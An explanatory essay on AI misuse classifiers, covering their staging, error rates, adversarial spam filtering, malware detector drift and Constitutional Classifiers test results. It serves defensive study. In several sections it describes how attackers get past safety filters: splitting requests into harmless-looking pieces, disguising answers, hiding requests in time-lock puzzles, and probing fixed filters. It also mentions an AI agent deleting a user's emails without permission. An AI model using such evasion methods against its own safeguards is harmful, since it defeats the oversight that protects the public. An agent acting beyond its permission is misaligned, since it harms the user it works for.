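# Robustness and flexibility in AI misuse safeguards: how classifiers are updated against new threats

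## What a misuse classifier does, and what robustness and flexibility mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain some science and engineering that would help a person make a chemical weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Developers use safeguards, which are measures to keep a model from helping with harmful tasks. One safeguard is training the model to refuse such requests, but training alone does not stop every jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Developers therefore also put safety classifiers, or guardrails, around the model. A safety classifier is a smaller model that reads requests, answers or both and decides whether to block them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run such classifiers and have published descriptions of them.

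### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier reads the request before the model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one of each in *Constitutional Classifiers*. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and after each token their output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Once the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer, but it cannot take back words the user has already seen.

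A classifier that sees only the answer may lack the context to judge it. "About two hours, and keep the lid on" could be about cooking a stew or making something dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Anthropic, replaces the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the answer together with the request that led to it.

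Reading all traffic with a second model takes computing power, so developers often arrange classifiers in stages. The first stage uses little computation to check every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate stage that uses more. The first stage can have a high rate of false alarms because it only escalates exchanges and never refuses them. In the final design of Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes as it writes. The system decides whether to block an escalated exchange using a weighted average of the two stages' scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, describes a first stage that checks only whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. A second model then classifies the answer using a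 taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk classes. In some higher-risk uses, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to resume or block it.

When a classifier flags a request, the simplest outcome is a refusal. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a milder one. If the cybersecurity classifier flags a request to Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning without switching models. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a blocked answer also triggers automated checks, with human review where needed, and misuse can lead to account suspension. Both companies run programmes through which vetted professionals can get wider access.

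These outcomes matter for counting costs. An innocent user who gets a somewhat weaker answer has lost less than one who gets none, and far less than one who loses an account. (Even a refusal may not be free. Anthropic charges for some requests that it stops before any output, in the categories where it reports its lowest rates of mistaken blocks.)

### Counting mistakes when harm is rare

A classifier can block a harmless request, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless requests that the classifier blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of all harmful requests that it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives. Sharma and colleagues searched for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while raising the false positive rate by at most half a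 percentage point on a collection of ordinary multi-turn conversations, with looser limits on two other sets of questions. A developer can also deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin.

The half a percent of harmless requests that are blocked should be judged against how rare harmful requests are. Suppose that a system receives one million requests, 100 of them harmful, and that its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented to illustrate the proportions.

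| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

Of roughly 5,095 blocks, 95 are correct. About 98% of all blocks hit harmless users. In general, if *r* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the false positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

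*rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

Better detection hardly changes the result. A classifier that caught all 100 harmful requests would still be wrong in about 98% of its blocks. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.05%, helps much more, but 84% of blocks would still be mistaken. The classifier could block only about one harmless request in 10,500 if mistaken blocks were to equal correct ones.

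The classifier is still useful, since it stops 95 of 100 dangerous requests, but a single block is weak evidence against the person who received it. A developer therefore has good reason to look at patterns before punishing anyone. OpenAI looks for repeated attempts and signs of escalation across an account. Repetition is an imperfect signal too, because mistaken blocks are unlikely to fall evenly on everyone. A toxicology student will probably meet far more of them than a novelist. An average over all traffic hides this difference, so it was sensible of Sharma and colleagues to test harmless chemistry questions separately.

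People can also disagree about what counts as harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a block on content outside the classifier's intended scope, which includes dual-use work, meaning research with both beneficial and dangerous applications. If a vaccine researcher asks a legitimate question in the dual-use area, blocking it does not count as a false positive. Published false positive rates may therefore understate how often classifiers block people who mean no harm.

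The usual measure for deliberate attacks is the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain the harmful answer. It differs from the false negative rate because an attempt can get past the classifier and still fail if the model itself refuses or gives a useless reply. Testers also have to decide how much detail makes an answer harmful. Sharma and colleagues had a model without safeguards answer the same questions, drew up a marking scheme from its answers, and scored each jailbroken answer against it. In their contest for human attackers, an answer counted if it reached half the unguarded model's score. Their automated tests used a different standard, so attack success rates from two tests can be compared only if both tests marked answers the same way.

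### Robustness: the worst case

Robustness is how well a safeguard holds up against people who deliberately try to get past it, including with variants it has not seen. Because attackers try many phrasings and keep the one that works, the natural measure of robustness is the worst result over all the variants an attacker may try. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences in machine learning, treats robustness as a separate dimension from ordinary performance.

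Let *D* be the set of changes an attacker may make to a harmful request, and let *L*(*d*) be 1 if the request gets its harmful answer after change *d* and 0 otherwise. The average failure is the mean of *L*(*d*) over *D*, and the worst-case failure is the maximum. A safeguard that stops 999 of 1,000 variants of a request has an average failure of 0.001 and a worst-case failure of 1.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) points to two drawbacks of training a classifier against the worst allowed change. The training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and finding the worst change is a hard optimisation problem. The second drawback is even harder to overcome for a chatbot, because *D* contains almost anything a person can type. Nobody can search all of it, so a test can only give the worst result found so far.

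Developers settle for measures of robustness that account for the attacker's effort. OpenAI, testing its model without the surrounding classifiers, gives an attacker *n* attempts and counts the defence as successful only if all *n* fail. This standard is strict. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once. Cunningham and colleagues count the serious weaknesses that paid attackers find per thousand attempts, and the hours they need to find them. On that view, robustness is roughly the effort a successful attack takes, which a defender can increase without making attacks impossible.

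Much of this work focuses on the universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert attempting a complex weapons process would need many detailed and reliable answers, so one leaked answer is of limited use. They sketch a simplified model in which the attacker must complete a chain of independent steps. If each step had an even chance of getting a usable answer, for example, ten steps would all succeed about once in a thousand tries. This estimate depends heavily on the steps being independent, and a universal jailbreak violates that assumption because the same method that works on the first step also works on the rest.

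### Flexibility, and two kinds of novelty

Flexibility is how quickly a developer can adapt a safeguard to a new threat, how few examples that takes, and how few side effects it causes. The time runs from the discovery of the threat until the repair is in place. It is part of the exposure window, which opens earlier, when the attack first succeeds. The examples are the observed attacks the developer needs to make a repair that works. Side effects include new mistaken blocks and lost protection elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, for instance, acknowledges that a new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

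All of this assumes that the repair brings the threat under control. A developer can add one exact sentence to a list of banned phrases within minutes, from a single example and with almost no side effects, but an attacker can get around the ban by changing one word. A fair test of flexibility therefore has to include variants of the new attack that the developer did not have when making the repair.

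Sharma and colleagues list flexibility as an aim separate from robustness and practicality. They want a safeguard to adapt both to new domains of harm and to new patterns of attack, and it helps to keep these two demands separate. For example, a bookshop's chatbot might have a classifier that stops it from revealing how detective novels end.

- **New form** is a known harm that someone asks for in an unfamiliar way. A customer asks for a crossword whose solution is the murderer's name. The rule already covers this, and the classifier fails to recognise it.
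- **New content** is a harm that the classifier was never taught to recognise. The shop starts selling recordings of football matches and wants the final scores kept secret as well. A customer may ask for a score in the plainest words, and the classifier will have no reason to object.

When a threat is new only in form, everyone agrees on the right decision, so the developer can take requests it already knows to be forbidden and rewrite them in the new style. New content requires someone to decide first what is now forbidden and what similar material is still allowed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

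A classifier may have to catch new content even when attackers have done nothing new. Anthropic lets Opus 5 answer some dual-use biology questions but diverts the same questions when users ask Opus 5.5. Its stated reason is that Opus 5.5 is more capable, which means a good answer could help someone more.

### The case for having both

The argument examined here is that a safeguard should both resist known misuse and be quick to change. Cunningham and colleagues state its premise outright when they say that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers tend to develop new methods against defences that used to work. If so, a developer needs a way to repair the safeguard after a failure. But a repair comes after at least one attacker has got through, so the protection already in place matters too. In this form the argument is hard to reject, but the two aims can interfere with each other,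 and this seems most likely in three places.

One problem is that the easiest way to cover variants nobody has seen is to block a wide range of requests related to the known harm. Most of the people this affects are harmless users, because they far outnumber those attempting misuse.

Retraining a classifier can also damage what already worked. It can shift the scores of requests unrelated to the new threat, and an attack that the old version stopped may succeed again. OpenAI reruns previously known jailbreaks against new models for this reason. Such checks delay a repair that is meant to be quick.

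A system that is easy to change can also be changed wrongly. A rule written in a hurry may be badly written, or may be based on a false report. Anthropic asks users to report mistaken blocks and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. That seems reasonable, given how many blocks are likely to be mistaken, but people who want the forbidden material can presumably send reports too, so someone has to tell genuine reports from false ones.

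Robustness and flexibility also support each other. A safeguard that takes weeks to defeat gives the developer weeks to notice the attempt, and the developer can use the attacks it finds and studies to train a more robust version. Blocked requests can warn of an attack. Anthropic suggests investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and updating the classifiers if a weakness turns up. This works best when an attacker fails several times before succeeding, because someone who arrives with a finished jailbreak may never be blocked.

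## Why fixed filters fail as threats change

Early spam filters learned from past mail which words were typical of spam, and at first they worked well. Spammers then began adding words typical of ordinary mail and breaking up suspicious words with stray punctuation. When developers changed the filters to catch these tricks, spammers found new ones. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) recounts this history and describes the same pattern in fraud detection, computer intrusion and web search. In web search, site owners adjust their pages to climb the rankings, and search engines keep changing how they rank.

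A fixed filter is one that nobody changes after release, whether it is a list of banned phrases or a trained classifier. Its accuracy can fall because the data it receives no longer resemble the data it learned from, a problem researchers call concept drift. Many learning methods allow for drift, but Dalvi and colleagues argue that these methods are not enough against spammers, because they allow the data to change over time but not in response to the filter, as spam does.

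### The spammer's cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues treat filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter. The spammer can alter spam but not other people's mail. Every alteration has a cost, and the spammer gains a fixed amount when a message gets through. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each word separately. The weight of a word *w* is

log [*P*(*w* | spam) / *P*(*w* | legitimate)],

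which is positive for words more common in spam and negative for words more common in ordinary mail. The filter adds up the weights, along with a term for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. If a message is over the threshold by a gap *g*, the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that lowers the total by at least *g*. The spammer makes those changes if they cost less than a successful message brings in, and otherwise sends the message as it is.

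Finding the exact optimum can take a very long time, but the paper gives a fast method that gets arbitrarily close. When every added word carries the same penalty, the spammer only has to add words, starting with the most innocent-looking, until the message passes.

A filter that expects this can work backwards. For an incoming message *x′*, it considers every spam message *x* that the spammer would have turned into *x′* and adds up their probabilities:

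*P*(*x′* arrives | spam) = Σ *P*(*x* | spam), over all *x* that the spammer would send as *x′*.

A spam message that the spammer would leave unchanged counts as its own disguise. A spammer who puts as little effort as possible into a disguise stops changing the message once it passes the filter, so messages that only just pass become suspect.

An experiment tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The original filter missed 94 of the undisguised spam messages. The table shows how many the original and adapted filters missed after the spammer disguised them.

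| What the spammer could do | Missed by the original filter | Missed by the adapted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past the original filter. The adapted filter recovered fully against this padding but only partly against replacing words with synonyms, which removes the telltale words altogether. The adapted filter did not block more legitimate mail.

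These results generously assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer plans as if the filter had not adapted. Dalvi and colleagues therefore let the game run for more rounds. After each round, the spammer fitted a new naive Bayes model to the filter's decisions and picked the words that looked most innocent under that model, and the filter adapted again. Words that the spammer had just used heavily began to count as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. Once they had disappeared from spam, they looked innocent again and the spammer went back to them, so the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels.

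This simulation does not prove that every such contest goes on forever. The paper does prove that a stable outcome exists in a simpler game, where each disguise either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible, but computing that outcome requires the probability of every possible message, which neither side knows. The set-up probably also contributed to the swings, because each new model was trained only on the latest round. A developer might reduce them by keeping old attacks in the training data. The adapting filter still beat a plain naive Bayes filter in every round, so adapting was worthwhile even though it did not end the contest.

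### Attackers can test a filter that stands still

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter perfectly. They study how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it, and they give efficient methods for doing this with linear filters, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does. They demonstrate the methods on real spam data.

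A fixed filter is easier to get past because what an attacker learns about it stays true. An attacker can spend a month on failed attempts and then use whatever works for as long as the filter stays in place. Malware developers similarly often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services and revise the code until no scanner flags it, according to research cited in *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection. The first copy a victim receives has therefore already passed those scanners.

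Changing the filter makes some of the attacker's knowledge outdated, but only if the new version does not share the old weakness. Published defences whose designers tested them only on fixed attacks have mostly failed against attackers who adapt.

### New forms, new content and more capable models

A classifier may also become less effective even if no attacker has studied it. Its training gives good reason to trust its decisions only on requests similar to the training examples, and a known harm in a new form may resemble none of them. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how Sangfor Technologies updates its guardrail, which did better than fixed guardrails on six new threats. They point out that an attack in a truly new form matches none of a developer's accumulated rules. A store of past attacks has a similar limit because it can't include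 attacks that haven't happened yet.

A request involving a new kind of harm causes a different failure. It looks ordinary, so a check for strange-looking input doesn't flag it, and no training example is labeled for that harm. The classifier still has to return an answer, and if most ordinary-looking requests in its training data were harmless, it will probably let this one through.

The developer may not notice drift for some time, because the most common way to detect it is to watch the error rate, which requires knowing which classifications were correct. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that in malware detection this information usually arrives after a significant delay. A chatbot developer has the same difficulty, because a harmful request that gets past the filter looks like any other successful conversation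 until someone reviews it.

New forms of request change what a filter receives. Even when the requests stay the same, a more capable model can change which of them should be labelled harmful. Anthropic, for example, lets one model answer certain biology questions but diverts the same questions when users put them to a stronger model. A filter that made no mistakes with the old model would then make some with the new one.

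New uses have a similar effect. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent, a model that acts through software, deleting a user's emails without permission. This is clearly unsafe, but it may not fit any definition of harmful content or a cyberattack, and a classifier trained to judge text may miss it.

### Good scores on old tests

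All these failures can stay hidden if the developer keeps using the same test. The best numbers on this come from malware research, because researchers there have large collections of programs with known dates and can test a detector on software that appeared after it was trained.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They measured detectors by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the detector flags):

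F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Two well-known malware detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83 when the years were mixed at random, so that the training data included apps from the same period as the test. The same detectors scored 0.58 and 0.32 when they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. Random mixing had given them examples of malware families that would not have existed yet in real use.

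The proportion of malware in the test data also affects the score. When the training data predated the test data, one version of the weaker detector scored 0.96 on test data that were 90% malware and 0.30 on data that were 10% malware, which is closer to what Android users encounter. A test set that is mostly attacks can therefore make a poor detector look excellent, for the same reason that most blocks are mistaken when harm is rare.

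Later work followed detectors for longer. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, trained several on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps up to 2025. These are the results for the one that did best at the start:

| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

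The false positive rate improved while the detector was failing, so a company that judged the detector by complaints from innocent users would have thought it was getting better. But results varied a lot from year to year, and on another dataset the same type of detector fell only from 0.86 to 0.68 over a shorter period. How fast a fixed filter decays seems to depend heavily on the data.

Updating a detector with labels for a small share of new apps gave over half the improvement of labelling them all. In Pendlebury and colleagues' study, the stronger of the two detectors averaged 0.58 over two years without updates. It averaged 0.71 when experts labelled the 1% of new apps it was least sure about, 709 in all, and 0.82 when they labelled all 71,988. The paper cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day, so labelling 709 apps would take about nine days and labelling all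 of them about 900.

The weaker detector reached only 0.68 even with every app labelled, which suggests that retraining cannot make up for a poor choice of app features. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), also warns that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, found the same over a longer period. They added 400 labelled apps every month, but the score of their better updating method still fell from 0.96 in 2014 to an average of 0.71 in 2018–2025. Without updates, no detector using the same kind of features exceeded 0.36 in that later period. Their other updating method scored 0.21, so updating does not guarantee even a modest score.

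By one measure, harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than malware had. A filter has to tell misuse apart from ordinary use, so changes in either can make it less accurate.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AI misuse. Many of these detectors are small models that look for particular permissions or functions in an app. A safety classifier built on a language model was trained on far more varied text and probably handles rewording better. Still, Mo and colleagues found that language-model guardrails performed much worse on unfamiliar data. One scored an F1 of 0.91 on new examples from its training datasets and 0.37 on two datasets it was not trained on. Two others fell from about 0.9 to 0.66. The unfamiliar datasets came from other sources and were not necessarily newer, so the test measures the effect of unfamiliar data rather than newer data. The scores would also be lower if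 those datasets contained fewer harmful examples.

If a developer tested the first of these guardrails on familiar data every year, its score would stay at 0.91. Ming and colleagues criticize the usual public benchmarks for guardrails on these grounds, because the benchmarks' coverage does not grow as new jailbreaks appear.

### A formal limit on filtering

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, under three assumptions, that no efficient prompt filter can work for some models. For those models, it is therefore impossible to build an efficient filter so good that it never needs replacing.

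- The filter runs much faster than the model. Its developer can try prompts on the model while training the filter, but the filter cannot see inside the model.
- The filter has to let through nearly all prompts from some varied source of harmless ones. Otherwise it could simply block everything.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time.

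A standard time-lock puzzle is to compute *r*^(2^*t*) modulo *n*, where *n* is the product of two large primes. Whoever chose the primes can use them to shorten the calculation. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to start with *r* and square *t* times in a row, and using more computers in parallel does not help. In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request behind one of these puzzles, inside a prompt that looks like any harmless one. The model has time to solve the puzzle but a fast filter does not, so the filter must either let harmful prompts through or block many harmless ones.

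The proof relies on a model that Ball and colleagues designed to find and follow hidden requests, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. However, they point to a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that also seemed contrived until 2016, when an attacker used it to steal over 60 million dollars. The example is a fair warning, but it doesn't show how often theoretical weaknesses turn into real ones.

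The paper also proves a similar result for filters that read the model's answers, and this one holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But this proof constructs the definition of harm as well as the model. The paper notes that a filter for answers is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. The result matters most for answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, and much less for a weapon recipe in plain language.

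The paper does not discuss filters that developers update after release. In the situation it constructs, updating the filter alone would not help, because the theorem rules out every fast filter, including updated ones. But the theorem assumes a fixed model, and a developer can also retrain or replace the model.

A filter with as much running time as the model can also solve the puzzle, so the main theorem no longer applies. Two further theorems cover slower filters, but they require a model that actively cooperates with the attacker using a cryptographic key. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need checking. This seems less worrying when the developer has trained both and the filter's task is much narrower.

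The theorem is a bigger problem for staged systems, because a fast first stage that sees only the prompt could not tell which exchanges to pass on. The theorem does not cover the linear probe of Cunningham and colleagues, which reads the model's internal activations. Experiments would have to show whether such a probe can detect a well-hidden request.

### Where fixed rules are enough

Fixed rules have several advantages. Comparing a request with a list takes almost no computing time, and an auditor can read the list to see exactly why the system blocked something. The same request gets the same result next month, so a business that builds on the model can test its product once and rely on the outcome. A fixed rule is also hard to corrupt because, unlike a filter that keeps learning from live traffic, it doesn't learn from what attackers send. A trained classifier that the developer doesn't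 update shares most of these advantages, although an auditor can't simply read why it blocked a request.

The spam game gives a condition under which a fixed filter is enough. Suppose the spammer gains at most *u* from a message and each unit of cost lowers the message's score by at most *k*. The spammer will not spend more than *u*, so no worthwhile disguise can lower the score by more than *ku*. A message more than *ku* over the threshold stays blocked, and Dalvi and colleagues show that the spammer's best plan is to send it unchanged. For example, if adding more than 20 words is not worthwhile and each word lowers the score by at most 0.3, disguise can lower the score by at most 6 points, so a message 7 points over the threshold stays blocked.

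Fixed rules remain adequate where harmful requests are hard to disguise, or where attackers would gain too little to justify the effort. They should stop casual misuse by people who ask plainly and give up when the system refuses. They also work well when they apply to actions instead of words. If an email program requires the user's confirmation before an agent deletes anything, the wording of the instruction to delete makes no difference. A cap on requests per account also applies regardless of wording, and it works at least while new accounts are hard to get.

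Fixed filters are poorly suited to requests for dangerous knowledge because rewording a request takes almost no effort and a determined attacker may value the answer highly. Fixed patterns are still an easy way for developers to block exact repeats of known attacks, and a language model can even write the patterns from a few examples. But developers need another method to catch reworded versions of those attacks.

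## Training a classifier from written rules

A classifier can learn to recognise reworded requests if its training data contain enough different wordings. Few people ask for help with chemical weapons, so a developer can't collect thousands of real examples. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write the examples instead. The model worked from a constitution, a list of rules on what is allowed and forbidden, and the researchers named the resulting safeguards Constitutional Classifiers. To cover a new kind of harm, a developer edits the rules and has the model write new examples.

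### From rules to a working classifier

The constitution printed in the paper deals with chemical weapons. Its short forbidden list covers obtaining, making and spreading the most strictly controlled chemicals, as well as ways around the controls. The allowed list is far longer and includes everyday chemistry, such as baking and fireworks, and ordinary requests that share words with the forbidden list, such as scaling up farm production. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as forging money, because this classifier screens only for chemical weapons and other safeguards have to deal with forgery.

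Turning the rules into a classifier takes five steps.

1. A helpful-only model, which is a model trained to answer everything, writes requests for each category in the constitution. It then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes refusals, which even a helpful-only model sometimes produces.
2. Language models and simple programs rewrite the examples. They translate and paraphrase them, put them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combine these changes. The meaning and the label stay the same.
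3. The developer adds a fixed collection of harmless requests. Anthropic got these from contractors and did not use its customers' conversations.
4. The developer trains the classifiers on all of this material.
5. The developer sets the thresholds, tests the system and puts it into service.

The rewriting step is the main protection against known harms in new forms. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally caught more attacks when the training data included more kinds of rewriting. Larger classifiers and more training data helped too.

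The allowed list helps the classifiers catch attacks as well as avoid blocking innocent users. Adding the examples generated from it improved detection by over 40% compared with using only the contractors' harmless requests. This is probably because the developer sets the threshold to keep false positives under a limit. A classifier that mistakes baking questions for weapons questions needs a high threshold to stay under that limit, and it then misses real attacks.

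More data did not always help. For an early prototype, the researchers also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones. They left this data out of the next version because the examples meant to be harmless were too close to the forbidden categories, which made harmless and forbidden content harder to tell apart.

Classifiers built on a model with no safety training did better than those built on a finished assistant. The researchers suspect that the assistant has already learned a broader definition of harm, for example that all talk of explosives is dangerous, which interferes with the narrower definition in the rules. If they are right, a developer who wants to redefine harm later should start from a model without safety training.

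### What happens when one rule changes

The constitution for the bookshop's chatbot forbids naming the murderer and allows discussion of the author, the setting and the price. The shop now wants football scores kept secret too. The table shows what the developer has to do.

| Step | Work after the edit |
|---|---|
| Rules | Forbid final scores, and allow nearby topics such as the offside rule and the history of the league |
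| Generated examples | Write examples for the new topics and correct any old labels that are now wrong |
| Rewriting | Rewrite the new examples |
| Contractors' harmless requests | Remove any that ask for a score |
| Training | Train again on the whole collection |
| Thresholds and tests | Repeat in full, including the tests on novels |

Correcting the old labels is easy to forget. Football was previously considered harmless, so the old data may contain "Who won on Saturday?" with the label "harmless". If that example stays in, the classifier is trained on contradictory labels for questions about football.

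A new form of request, such as the crossword that gives away the murderer, doesn't require new rules. The developer adds crosswords to the kinds of rewriting, then has the forbidden examples already in the collection rewritten as crosswords. The developer still has to train and test the classifier again. These steps probably account for most of the delay whether or not the rules change, since a model does nearly all of the writing.

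A developer can use the same procedure to reduce mistaken blocks. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues looked for harmless topics that a classifier blocked too often, added them to the allowed list and retrained it. The classifier then made fewer mistaken blocks. Edits can also cover much more than one rule, as when Anthropic rewrote its biology rules in August 2026.

The researchers built classifiers from two different constitutions, which is good evidence that the method works for more than one set of rules. They also say they could adapt their classifiers quickly when they noticed weaknesses during development, without collecting data by hand, but they don't report how long an edit takes from start to finish. They also changed the underlying model, the amount of data and the kinds of rewriting between the two constitutions, so the comparison doesn't show how much work it takes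 to change a rule alone.

### Judging an answer before it is finished

The output classifier makes a new estimate after every token, but each training example has only one label, which applies to the whole answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore train the classifier to predict that label from every possible beginning of the answer. Let *y* be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and let *p*<sub>*t*</sub> be the estimate after *t* of the answer's *T* tokens. Training minimises

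Σ<sub>*t*=1…*T*</sub> *B*(*y*, *p*<sub>*t*</sub>) + *λN*, where *B*(*y*, *p*) = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*).

*B* is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. *N* measures how badly the classifier predicts the next token, and *λ* sets how much *N* counts. *N* is meant to stop the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely.

The system cannot resume an answer after stopping it, so the highest estimate so far matters more than the current one. Training therefore gradually replaces *p*<sub>*t*</sub> with the maximum of *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*t*</sub>. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects what the classifier learns.

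The researchers also checked whether the classifier stops answers soon enough. In a test with 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, it stopped 117 only after harmful information had appeared.

### The prototype and its successor

Anthropic published results for two versions of its first-generation classifier in early 2025. Human testers spent thousands of hours on one version, and the low refusal rate in the paper comes from the other, so quoting the two figures together wrongly implies that one version had both results.

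The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the search (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One had seemed to, but only because a software fault let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product.

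The successor covered only chemical weapons. Its developers made the classifiers smaller, greatly expanded the allowed list and reset the thresholds. In an automated test with 10,000 prompts, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% with the classifiers, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. The researchers had removed prompts that failed against a helpful-only model, so the 86% refers to a selection of strong attacks. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

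The classifiers would have blocked chemists more often than the average user. They blocked 3.4% of real conversations about chemistry, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. They blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam collection but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder collection of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues think the cause is the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry, which they expect to improve.

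In February 2025, Anthropic then opened a version for chemical weapons to the public for a week, with eight questions to get past. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants had by the end. One of the four had found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's to be borderline universal.

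The conditions favoured the attackers. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week.

The software developer Simon Willison criticised the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The prototype's test supports his criticism. Over 30 reports got a usable answer to the easiest question, but only four got one to the hardest. The main result, that nobody found a universal jailbreak, does not show this difference. An attacker who needs only one missing fact could do real damage with a partial jailbreak.

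### Reading the request and the answer together

Later tests found two kinds of attack that the first generation of classifiers handled badly. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and have the model put them together. They could also have the model disguise its answer. Both attacks exploited the fact that one classifier saw only the request and the other saw only the answer.

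These attacks make the model perform worse, since it has to put effort into the disguise. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions under two such attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between them worried the researchers, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

A classifier that reads only the answer gives the same words the same score whatever the user asked, so it will get some cases wrong however good its rules and training data are.

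Sharma and colleagues anticipated this gap and tried to close it by training the input classifier to block any attempt to agree on a code with the model, whatever the code was for. This rule also blocks harmless puzzles, and it still misses disguised requests that look innocent until the model begins to answer.

The repair was the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. It needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues took an ordinary input classifier, trained on the usual synthetic data, and let it read the answer too. In their tests, serious weaknesses turned up less than half as often as before. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

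This is fairly good evidence that the design was at fault, but the exchange classifier was also larger than the output classifier it replaced, which may explain part of the improvement. The exchange classifier increased the cost of the safeguards by 50%.

### Making the second reading cheap

Arranging a small and a larger classifier in stages, as a cascade, reduces this cost. If the small classifier costs *c*<sub>1</sub> per exchange, the larger one costs *c*<sub>2</sub>, and a share *e* of the exchanges goes on to the larger one, the average cost is

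*c*<sub>1</sub> + *ec*<sub>2</sub>.

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier's compute, *c*<sub>2</sub>, is set to 1, the cascade's average compute was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The small classifier used more than three quarters of that, so the way to save more was to reduce the compute used for screening.

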